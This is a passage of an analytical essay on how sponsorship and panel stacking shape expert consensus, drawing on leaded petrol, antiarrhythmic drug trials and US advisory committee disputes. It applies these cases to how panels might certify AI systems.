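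Leake was limited in whom he could examine and for how long. The typical exposure was about two years, and the committee acknowledged that its negative result held only for that period. All the subjects were adult men, so the study left out children, whom later research found to be the most sensitive group. Leaded petrol had never exceeded 5% of sales in either city, so nobody there could have breathed air like that of a country where nearly every car burned it.

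The committee had only estimates for that. Kovarik describes one by Hunt, who relied on a test at the Ethyl Corporation's laboratory in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Hunt's "very tentative" estimate was 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. By the 1960s, according to Nriagu, city air contained more than 1 microgram, at least fifty times as much. Enormous growth in traffic explains some of the gap, but the company's figure had also made Hunt's estimate far too low.

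The committee reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. Its seven members cautioned that their sample was small and the exposure brief, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body causes poisoning or chronic disease. They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress to fund it. A second conference, with Hamilton and union delegates present, adopted the report unanimously. Charles-Edward Winslow of Yale had also wanted to recommend a continued search for other additives, but according to Needleman and Gee, the final report omitted this.

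The 1926 finding was mostly genuine, judged by whether an opinion would be as prominent without the interested party's help. The company did not choose the committee or pay for its study, though it did supply some of the numbers. Newspapers widely reported that the committee had given the fuel a clean bill of health, but the committee had said only that it could not yet justify a ban. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop disparaging Ethyl petrol, on the ground that the fuel was "entirely safe" to the health of motorists and the public.

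### The follow-up goes to Cincinnati

The Public Health Service never carried out the long study the committee had asked for, but Kehoe at least began one. *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use* (Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues, 1928) explains that, since there was no evidence of immediate danger, the work should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the service's supervision. Nriagu presents this as advice from Kehoe that the service followed. In the 1928 report, Kehoe seems to describe a decision already made and does not say who made it.

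That report is more candid than its sponsorship might suggest, and it shows how quickly it was becoming impossible to determine whether leaded petrol was safe. Kehoe's team wanted to compare garage mechanics who had worked on cars burning leaded petrol with mechanics who never had. By 1927 the fuel had spread so far that it was "practically impossible" to find an unexposed group with any certainty. The team used mechanics from an earlier round of tests instead. It also recruited 42 tank-wagon drivers from a town without leaded petrol, but they refused to give samples. The committee had approved the fuel on condition that someone keep monitoring its effects, but the approval allowed the fuel to spread, leaving fewer unexposed people for comparison.

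Kehoe went on to direct the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati, which the lead industry built and equipped. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. The university paid him a dollar a year, and the industry paid the rest of his salary and financed most of his research. In a letter to the university's president, he described the laboratory as "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead. Needleman and Gee report that the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and funded all studies of the additive for forty years.

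Kovarik summarizes Kehoe's position in four claims: people absorb lead naturally, the body can cope with it, lead does no harm below a threshold, and the public was far below that threshold. The first claim depended on the choice of comparison group. Kehoe compared men who handled the compound with other men in the same plants and found lead in both. When critics objected that the second group was contaminated too, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them as well. He concluded that some lead in the body was normal and that this amount was harmless.

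Kehoe may have been honest. The lead industry may have funded him because his views already favored its product, a process called industrial selection. But no rival laboratory had the money to test his claims. By the early 1970s, according to Nriagu, American cars were emitting more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, accidentally discovered how much lead was in his surroundings while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating the samples, and he had to learn to keep it out to get a usable result.

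In a 1965 paper, *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as they would have naturally. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, about a two-thousandth of the level in cities. Patterson used geological evidence to estimate lead levels before mining began. Kehoe had only compared contaminated people with each other, so the levels he called "normal" were just typical of a contaminated population. Later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments confirmed Patterson's conclusion.

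The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper. He recommended publication so that others could see the errors, and wrote that the argument must be "faced and demolished". Both men testified to a Senate subcommittee the following year. Patterson said that health agencies had abandoned their duty by working with the lead industry to decide whether the public was in danger.

Patterson suffered professionally for this work. Needleman and Gee report that he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that trustees of his university asked for his dismissal. The oil industry had therefore been helping to fund a scientist whose findings undermined its position. He was free to do the work partly because his funding was for geochemistry, where nobody expected a finding about petrol.

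Patterson's measurements showed high lead levels but did not prove harm, and they were not enough on their own to get lead removed from petrol. General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, and this gave the car industry its own reason to drop the additive. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first health-based limit in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson, who had the main responsibility for drafting it, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) how much they depended on independent scientists. Strong evidence that low doses lowered children's intelligence came in 1979. The two sides also fought over who sat on expert panels about lead, in 1972 and again in 2002.

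### Extra heartbeats in place of survival

The second case began with a plausible inference. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that come before the heart has filled. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so cardiologists inferred that suppressing them with a drug would save lives.

To sell such a drug, a company had to satisfy the FDA. Someone had to choose the endpoint, the outcome a trial counts. Patients care about deaths, but counting them takes large, long trials. Extra heartbeats are a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters.

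Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, uses the philosopher Bennett Holman's account to describe how the surrogate was chosen. The FDA and the drug companies jointly organised a conference to settle the matter. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the expert panel, set the agenda with company support, and most speakers favoured the surrogate. Critical researchers asked several times to discuss whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths, but Morganroth steered the meeting away from the question. The FDA accepted the surrogate, although several of its own staff acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee that the drugs would work.

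The companies then promoted the idea to doctors. They had the same studies published several times, distributed reprints, paid sympathetic cardiologists to run seminars, and sometimes hindered the publication of contrary results. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. The FDA had approved the drugs only for life-threatening arrhythmias and some that caused symptoms. Doctors prescribed them much more widely, just as the public had taken the 1926 report to show more than it did.

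In 1987 researchers at 27 centres began the publicly funded Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test whether the drugs reduced deaths among heart attack survivors. They randomly assigned 1,455 patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial in April 1989, after following patients for an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
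|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. A cardiologist writing for NIH, the US medical research agency, compares hearing the news to learning that President Kennedy had been shot. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* records that a follow-on trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early, after too many treated patients died in the first two weeks.

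Leefmann takes Holman's history as given. In the more usual account, doctors made an honest mistake by trusting a plausible mechanism until a proper trial proved them wrong. Cardiologists had their own reasons to believe the theory, and a surrogate endpoint that made trials cheaper appealed even to people with no financial stake in a drug company. Some cardiologists would surely have accepted the theory without the companies' influence, but it is less likely that the objections would have received so little attention.

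### Following every rule

If a regulator had audited the company trials, it might have found nothing wrong with them. Leefmann uses this to test two philosophical accounts of what is wrong with biased research.

Alexander Reutlinger's account is about evidence. Research is biased when scientists make false claims about how strongly their data support a hypothesis. Let H be the claim that a drug helps patients, E the result of a trial, and B whatever the field already accepts. In standard probability notation, E supports H when

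P(H | E, B) > P(H | B),

that is, when H is more probable with the trial result than without it. Scientists must also take account of all the relevant data they have. One case that fails this requirement is a trial of the painkiller Celebrex, in which researchers claimed fewer side effects on the strength of the first six months alone.

The heart-drug researchers pass this test. They had inherited B, which included the mistaken belief that suppressing extra beats prevents deaths. Given that belief, a trial showing that the drug suppressed them did make it more likely that the drug helped. There was contrary evidence, but favourable papers far outnumbered it, and an ordinary researcher could not know how the conference had gone.

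On Torsten Wilholt's account, research is biased when scientists break their community's shared standards to get a result they prefer. But the surrogate endpoint was the shared standard, so the researchers pass this test as well. Leefmann still thinks a social account like this can explain the case if people use it to ask whether the community's way of setting standards keeps its beliefs responsive to evidence. A conference where the chair deflects the main objection does little to keep them responsive.

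Leefmann considers a simpler reply, that the problem was one of evidence because the panel endorsed a claim its evidence did not support. Leefmann answers that choosing an endpoint also involves a judgement about how much risk of error to accept, which no theory of evidence can settle. The reply seems stronger than Leefmann allows, since the panel treated an open question as closed. Either way, an auditor who looked only at the trials would have missed the problem.

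Lead fits the argument less well. Leake's study met, and probably exceeded, the standards of its time. Kehoe's early comparison of workers within one plant fell short of those standards. Edsall and Henderson criticized it at the 1925 conference, so experts had noticed the flaw long before Patterson.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

*When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), by the philosopher Boaz Miller, proposes a way to judge an expert consensus from outside. Experts may agree because they know something, or because of shared interests, pressure or luck. Miller proposes trusting a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gives three conditions that make the other explanations unlikely. First, the experts use the same terms and standards of evidence, so they agree in substance and not only in words. Second, several different kinds of evidence appear to support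 the same conclusion. Third, the experts are socially diverse, for instance in where they work and who pays them, so no single interest can account for their agreement.

The 1960 consensus on lead fails Miller's conditions badly. Nearly all the evidence came from one laboratory with one source of funding. The experts also did not share a vocabulary. Kehoe counted only people with recognisable illness as poisoned, while Patterson thought that harm increased continuously with dose and that everyone might be poisoned to some extent. Someone applying these conditions in 1960 would have had good reason to distrust the consensus without knowing any toxicology.

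The January 1926 report is a harder case, because the agreement on it comes close to meeting Miller's conditions. Academics, officials and trade unionists all accepted the report, and Leake had used clinical examinations and tests of blood and faeces, though all from the same 252 men. Perhaps the agreement should come close to meeting the conditions, since what the committee said was defensible. The claim that leaded petrol was entirely safe would not have met them, because no such group had ever agreed on it.

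The consensus on the heart drugs could have passed Miller's conditions. The panel looked diverse because it included academics, company staff and regulators. Population studies, physiology and drug trials all seemed to support the theory, though none of them tested whether reducing extra beats reduced deaths. The best clue was that companies seeking approval called a drug effective if it suppressed extra beats, while doctors writing prescriptions meant that it kept patients alive. An organiser who knew Miller's conditions could also meet the one on diversity by inviting the right mix of people and then choosing who spoke.

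### Proxies and follow-up for an AI verdict

A panel certifying AI systems will need proxies even more than cardiologists did, since it can't wait to count catastrophes. Suppose a panel of nine decides, before it has seen any system, to approve those that refuse 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests. The refusal rate is quick to measure, as extra heartbeats were, but it may not predict safe behaviour over years of use by people trying to get round the refusals. A developer who gets this proxy accepted at the drafting stage never has to argue that it predicts the safety of any particular product. All nine members could then honestly apply the rule, make no mistakes in applying it, and unanimously approve an unsafe system.

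People who want a safe system refused certification can use the same method by demanding a proxy test that no system could pass. A sound result can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the 1989 findings on heart-attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Some proxies are good; lowering blood pressure, for example, does prevent strokes. The lead and heart-drug cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often a convenient test misleads.

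Correction took about forty years for lead but far less time for the heart drugs. The heart-drug researchers had public money, a placebo group and a rule for stopping early, and they had their answer within two years of starting. The lead committee asked for further study but could not fund it, set a date for it or withdraw its verdict, and the company with the most to lose ended up in charge of the research.

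An AI regulator could assign the follow-up to outsiders, but it would struggle to copy the rest of the heart trial. A system that everyone uses leaves no placebo group, much as Kehoe could no longer find unexposed mechanics by 1927, and a severe enough failure would leave no time to reassess the system. A partial remedy is to have approval lapse on a fixed date unless an outside body has completed the follow-up. Under that rule, the Ethyl Corporation, which prospered without a public study, would have had to press for one. But a rival, or a campaigner with allies in the legislature, could then cause a false refusal by blocking the outside body's budget.

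## Appointment records: how expert panels have been stacked and purged

Choosing the experts on a panel is a direct way to get a favourable verdict, but companies seldom have the power to do it. The Ethyl Corporation did not choose the seven experts who reviewed leaded petrol in 1926. In most documented cases, a public official changed the panel's membership, sometimes after a company complained about a member.

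### Seating sympathetic experts

In the early 1970s the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to convene a panel that would give an independent opinion on lead in the air. Some of the panel's members, consultants and contributors had worked for the oil and lead-additive industries or taken their money. Bridbord and Hanson recall that, because of these ties, the EPA did not base its health assessment on the panel's 1972 report. The lead industry cited the report in its publicity as evidence that leaded petrol was no danger to health.

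Bridbord and Hanson don't say that anyone picked the members to protect the lead industry, and perhaps nobody needed to. The industry had paid for most of the research since Kehoe's day, so a council that looked for people with long publication records would have found many who had taken industry money.

The EPA instead sought advice by printing seven questions in the *Federal Register*, the government's journal of official notices, and inviting any scientist to answer. One question was how much of a hazard lead in settled dust posed to children. Some of the answers exposed weaknesses in the equation the agency had used to link lead in air to lead in blood. They also helped shift its case towards contaminated dirt and dust, which small children swallow, and the final rule rested partly on that argument. An open call avoids the risk of a stacked panel, but a well-organised industry can still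 send in more answers than anyone else.

The choice of members was plainly deliberate in 2002, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) committee on childhood lead poisoning was about to consider lowering the official blood lead threshold again. The threshold had come down in stages from 30 micrograms per decilitre in 1975 to 10 in 1991. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lead Poisoning Prevention Panel Influenced by Industry* (2002) reports that a few weeks before the meeting, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, rejected the researchers whom CDC staff had nominated, dropped a sitting member whom they wanted as the next chair, and appointed five other people.

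One of the five, the toxicologist William Banner, had testified for the paint maker Sherwin-Williams. He held that no study had adequately shown harm to children's thinking below 70 micrograms, seven times the threshold then in force. Another appointee's funders included two companies that Rhode Island was suing over lead paint. The government's standard vetting found no financial conflict that legally barred either of them.

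The department defended its appointments by saying that the choice belonged to the secretary. A spokesman said it took recommendations from inside and outside government and was not bound by any agency's nominations. The vetting also gave it some grounds for calling its appointees fit to serve. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says all five were likely to oppose a tighter standard. But one of them, Sergio Piomelli, is on Bridbord and Hanson's list of scientists who helped get lead out of petrol. Both descriptions of him may be right, since someone can believe that 40 micrograms is dangerous and still doubt the evidence about 5.

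The threshold stayed at 10 until 2012, when the CDC adopted a reference value of 5 after a later committee had concluded that no level of lead was safe for children. The union's sources expected the original nominees to act much sooner, but nobody can check whether they would have.

### Removing critics in the name of independence

In 2006 the EPA convened five outside scientists to review the risks of deca, a flame retardant that had been found in young children. The chair was Deborah Rice, a toxicologist for the state of Maine who had worked at the EPA and won one of its top research awards. The panel submitted its report in February 2007. In May the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, wrote to the EPA that Rice "might lack the impartiality and objectivity" the job required. Its reasons included that Rice had told Maine's legislature that deca was dangerous and that the state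 should phase it out.

The EPA dismissed Rice and in August issued a revised report without her comments or her name. In a notice in the new version, the agency says only that it left out one of five reviewers because of "the perception of a potential conflict of interest".

Needleman (2008) objects in *The Case of Deborah Rice* that the council never disputed the report's content and that the EPA never examined the charge of bias. Needleman is a friend of Rice. His 1979 study provided strong early evidence that low doses of lead harm children's intelligence. In 1991, two psychologists who had testified for makers of leaded additives accused him of scientific misconduct, and his university cleared him after open hearings.

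The council's complaint had some logic, since a judge who had lobbied for a ban would be expected to step aside from a case about it. But toxicologists usually form opinions about the chemicals they study, and one who thinks a chemical is dangerous may well tell a legislature. John Dingell, a congressman investigating the EPA's panels, pointed out that the council had not accused Rice of any financial interest. The council's argument seemed to treat expertise as a disqualification, while the agency routinely used chemical industry employees as reviewers.

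In October 2017 the EPA turned a similar idea into a general rule. Its administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees, but not scientists who took money from the companies the EPA regulates. The rule made an exception for state, local and tribal agencies. Pruitt's reason sounded reasonable, since an adviser who depends on an agency for money might hesitate to contradict it.

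A rule that bars agency grant holders from a panel can change the panel's verdict without mentioning anyone's opinions. Suppose 40 toxicologists are qualified to judge a chemical, and they split evenly on whether it is dangerous. Half of them hold agency grants, and 15 of those 20 think the chemical is dangerous, compared with 5 of the other 20. If the agency bars the grant holders, the remaining toxicologists favour the chemical 15 to 5.

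A rule against company money alone would bias the same pool in the opposite direction. Treating both kinds of money alike would be fairer, but it might leave very few candidates. AI panels would face the same choice. A ban on company money would exclude many of the people who build AI, as Ball's reply to Tegmark implied, and a ban on money from charities that worry about AI would exclude many of the critics. Whoever writes the independence rule therefore has some control over the verdict, even if someone else picks the members.

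In February 2020 a federal judge in New York vacated Pruitt's rule, and in April the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA had not properly explained why it was abandoning its earlier view that grants did not compromise advisers. In a separate suit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, the First Circuit ruled that courts could review whether an agency had balanced its panels fairly. It said agencies must "avoid inappropriate influences by both the appointing authority and any special interest". Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, relied on that decision six years later in a much larger case about vaccines.

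### Minority opinions and pressure from outside

Tobacco companies also benefited from panels they did not control. In the 1990s Canada set up expert committees on less harmful cigarettes and gave seats to company scientists. At least three of the ten members in 1996 worked for R. J. Reynolds or Imperial Tobacco. They could not outvote the other members, but the committee printed pro-industry minority opinions directly beneath the majority's conclusions in its report, as did a second committee in 1998. William Rickert, who chaired both, wrote in a preface of "major disagreement" about whether nicotine was addictive. A few years later his testing laboratory signed a $950,000 contract with Philip Morris.

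Publishing dissent is usually good practice, because a panel that hides it can pass off a narrow majority as general agreement. But in Canada, it also let a few company employees make a widely accepted fact look like an open question. A panel can reduce this harm by printing each dissenter's employer and funders beside the dissent.

In 1999, the FDA asked the US Institute of Medicine how to assess cigarettes sold as less harmful. The institute did not allow company scientists on its committee. Philip Morris tried to influence the committee from outside, according to Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), who studied the company's internal files. A lobbying firm suggested that the company either get a respected scientific organisation to set up a parallel panel, which would later bring Philip Morris into the discussion, or approach the committee directly.

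The company chose the direct approach. Its scientists wrote that the committee seemed to lack in-depth knowledge of cigarettes, offered to supply it, and cited the Canadian committees as a precedent. Its lawyers compiled a report on every member. The institute then sent the manufacturers twelve questions and invited them to give presentations. At Philip Morris, lawyers and executives checked the presentations beforehand. Conflict-of-interest rules did not cover reviewers of the committee's draft, one of whom was a lawyer from a firm that represented the tobacco industry.

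A few months before the report came out, Philip Morris invited nine of the twelve committee members to apply for research grants. One of them planned to, but his university's president blocked the application because the programme's terms required the research to serve the company's business needs.

The report, published in February 2001, gave the industry some of what it wanted. The committee found no evidence for a safe level of smoking, though the companies had argued that one probably existed, and it set tougher preliminary tests than Philip Morris had proposed. But its overall staged testing scheme resembled the company's. It also recommended letting manufacturers launch ordinary cigarettes without prior approval if they certified that these were no more harmful than similar existing ones. In Huber's terms, only cigarettes advertised as safer would face screening. A Philip Morris vice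 president wrote that the principles "appear to track so well with our position".

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the committee might have reached the same conclusions anyway. The institute made the companies' submissions public, which allowed John Slade, a physician who worked on tobacco control, to send the committee a point-by-point rebuttal.

### A panel built for one report

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that advise the US government. Each committee must have a charter, meet in public and open its records. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in terms of the points of view represented and the work the committee does. The law exempts some groups, including those that only exchange information with an official.

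In spring 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited the scientists John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer for what became the Climate Working Group. All five had questioned mainstream climate science or policy. The White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment. The new group met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

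A court later made the department release its emails, and the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes several of them. One official told the group that its "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten human health, which is the basis for much of US climate policy. The official added that the EPA wanted the document to be "DOE-branded", meaning it would carry the Energy Department's name. Others passed on the EPA's deadlines. The fund was a plaintiff and chose which emails to highlight, but they show a panel working to the timetable of a regulator that meant to use its report.

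The report, published in July 2025, argued that warming might do less economic damage than most people believed and that aggressive policies against it could do more harm than good. The EPA cited it 22 times in its proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. More than 85 scientists published a 459-page rebuttal of the report.

The five members had held such views for years and may have believed what they wrote. The department made those views more prominent by giving them a government label and a place in a federal rulemaking. By the test of prominence, this was manufactured doubt with a government as the interested party.

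The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued. The department replied that the group had only exchanged facts and information, and that the case was moot because the group had disbanded soon after the lawsuit. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young rejected both arguments. He ruled that the group "was a Federal Advisory Committee" and had broken the law (Bloomberg Law, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026).

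The ruling left the report on government websites. Young declined to make the department take it down or stop using it, and dismissed the EPA from the suit for lack of persuasive evidence. The department welcomed that part of the decision and said the plaintiffs were trying to silence scientists who had pointed out that climate science was "far from settled". The Environmental Defense Fund called the EPA's proposal "forever tainted" and demanded its withdrawal. Young ruled on how the department ran the group, which remained dissolved, and did not decide whether the report's science was sound.

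### Replacing a whole committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the CDC, and the law requires insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to the patient. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members. He said the committee would no longer be "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", as quoted in California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel*.

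Kennedy was in effect accusing the old committee of manufactured consensus. The history of lead and heart drugs shows that this can happen, and researchers have studied whether members of other panels who have company ties are more likely to vote in favour of companies. But Kennedy did not check which members had such ties before dismissing them. He announced the first replacements two days later. Selection had usually taken about two years and included an open call for candidates, letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms.

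The new committee soon changed several recommendations. In June it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative. In September it voted to replace routine COVID-19 vaccination with individual decisions by patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. The following month the health department cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new committee.

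The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged these changes in court. On 16 March 2026 Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, found that they would probably win their challenges to the committee's membership and the January schedule. He wrote that, on the most generous reading, only six of the committee's 15 members at the time had meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended 13 appointments, the three votes and the January cuts, but did not assess the two newest members, whom Kennedy had appointed after the plaintiffs filed their motion.

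The government argued that the committee was balanced because its members all had advanced degrees and came from varied clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, such as psychiatry or emergency medicine, but held that a vaccine committee needs expertise in vaccines. The government had relied on the short biographies on the committee's website, and Murphy acknowledged that fuller evidence might show more relevant experience. The ruling is preliminary and does not decide whether Kennedy exercised undue influence over the committee, so it does not settle whether he chose people for their opinions.

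The government appealed only the part of the order that blocked the 13 appointments. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complain that one judge "has frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Another government filing, *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), raises the possibility that the plaintiffs lack standing to challenge the appointments, or that appointments are not final decisions that courts can review. If the First Circuit agreed with either argument, outsiders would find it much harder to challenge a stacked panel.

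The court heard the appeal on 6 October. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that some judges were uneasy about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know "precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". The plaintiffs' lawyer defended the order as an important protection for public health.

The committee is not functioning and has not met since the ruling. Murphy had foreseen this, asking "how can a committee meet without nearly the entirety of its membership?" (quoted in BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy’s changes to ACIP vaccine schedules*). IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (10 November 2026) describes a conference session at which Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, listed pending decisions, including measles vaccination during an outbreak and updated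 advice on seasonal vaccines. Medical societies have issued their own recommendations, but these cannot replace the committee's role in deciding insurance coverage.

Both sides say they want a functioning committee. If a lawsuit similarly stopped an AI panel from meeting and the default was to wait, every safe system in the queue would receive a false refusal, whether or not the lawsuit was justified.

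A new charter, issued in June 2026, narrows the committee's role in recommending vaccines. It also broadens the membership criteria, according to Pkhakadze (2026), in *CDC vaccine advisory panel revises charter, broadens membership criteria and review scope*. Murphy had compared the appointees with the kinds of expertise the old charter required. Similar appointees might meet the broader criteria. Critics fear that the new charter will let Kennedy further restrict access to vaccines, as reported in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*.

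The health department is taking nominations for the committee until 31 December. Kennedy has also been recruiting for a separate body, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026).

Democratic administrations have emptied panels too. In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of two of the agency's science committees. He said the previous administration had skewed the committees, and he invited the dismissed members to reapply. An official who clears out a panel will nearly always say it was already captured. Sometimes that is true, so an outright ban on dismissals would protect captured panels as well as honest ones.

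### What the law caught, and how late

| Roster change | First ruling against it | Delay | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA bars its grant holders, October 2017 | February 2020 | 27 months | Grant holders had lost their seats or given up their grants |
| Energy Department forms a climate group, spring 2025 | January 2026 | About 9 months | The EPA had used the group's report in a proposed rule |
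| Health secretary replaces the vaccine committee, June 2025 | March 2026 | 9 months | The new members had voted to change three recommendations |

Nobody has to approve a committee's balance before it starts work, so enforcement usually depends on outsiders, who have to learn what happened, show that it harmed them and pay for a lawsuit. In the vaccine case, the medical groups were already in court over a different order by July 2025 but did not add their challenge to the appointments until November.

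Courts can also undo some results more easily than others. When Murphy suspended a vote, the old recommendation came back into force. The climate report had no legal force to suspend, and people had already read it. A panel's verdict on an AI model would probably be more like the report if a company had relied on it to release the model's weights for anyone to download. A later ruling that the panel was stacked could not recall the downloaded copies.

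Federal regulations used to require agencies to write a plan for balancing each committee's membership, and Murphy used the vaccine committee's plan as evidence of what balance would look like. The government dropped that requirement in December 2025, so a future plaintiff may have no such plan to cite.

The vaccine appointments were vulnerable because so many members lacked the relevant expertise and Kennedy had skipped the usual steps. If he had spent two years recruiting well-published vaccine specialists who all leaned the same way, Murphy would have had far weaker grounds for faulting the appointments. The 2002 lead appointments were closer to that hypothetical case. No court ruled on them, and most of what the public knows about them comes from a congressional staff review and interviews with people involved.

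The other cases came to light in similar ways. Lawsuits forced Philip Morris to release the documents that revealed its approach to the Institute of Medicine, and scholars did not publish their account until 2013, twelve years after the report. The climate group's emails came out under a court order. In 2002 the health department alone had 258 advisory panels and appointed about 450 scientists to them each year. Nobody has examined more than a few of those appointments closely, so the known cases don't show how common stacking is. They probably overrepresent clumsy attempts, because an official who chose plausible people and put nothing in writing would have left little for anyone to leak or sue over.

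## Measured effects of funding: study reviews, committee votes and trials

Court files and leaked emails show that interested parties try to buy or choose favourable experts, but not how much the source of funding usually affects what experts conclude. To measure that, researchers have to compare many sponsored findings with unsponsored ones, or run an experiment in which they decide who pays.

### Who wrote the review

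In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They collected 106 reviews of research on passive smoking and checked which authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

Researchers commonly express such a gap as a risk ratio or an odds ratio. A risk ratio divides one group's percentage by the other's, here 94% by 13%, which gives about 7. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, here 29 to 2 by 10 to 65, which gives about 94. When the outcome is common, an odds ratio can make the same data sound far more dramatic than a risk ratio does.

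After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero still found an odds ratio of 88. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few reviews (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). None of the other factors predicted a review's conclusion. Looking for bad scholarship would have been a poor way to identify the industry's reviews.

Of the 106 reviews in the study, 37% took the industry's side. Excluding those by industry-affiliated authors, 13% of the rest did. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the industry's authors changed the apparent balance of opinion. The study doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have sought out people who already doubted the danger, which would be industrial selection.

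*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* lists similar results for other products. Reviewers with industry ties were five times as likely as others to report no link between sugary drinks and weight gain. Among authors who wrote about heart attacks and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, those who favoured the drug were 4.3 times as likely to have financial conflicts as those who did not favour it.

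### Sponsored drug trials

The tobacco reviews are an extreme case. For ordinary medical research, the standard source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies funded in other ways.

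| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

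A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if half of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The team rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The estimate for harms is based on so few papers that the true effect could be large in either direction.

Sponsored studies did better than others on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The team found no difference on the other standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many patients they lost track of. Companies have money to run trials properly and regulators to satisfy, which may explain the better blinding. Bravo and Elliott conclude in *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility* that commercial interests can make research more reliable as well as less.

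Standard checks cover how a study was carried out, but a sponsor can get a favourable answer beforehand by choosing what to study. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge, 2020) describes how industry-funded experiments on bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that is toxic because it resembles oestrogen, kept using a strain of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen. A team could assign such rats at random, blind the technicians, report every result and still learn almost nothing about the danger. Testing a new drug against a placebo when an effective treatment exists has a similar effect.

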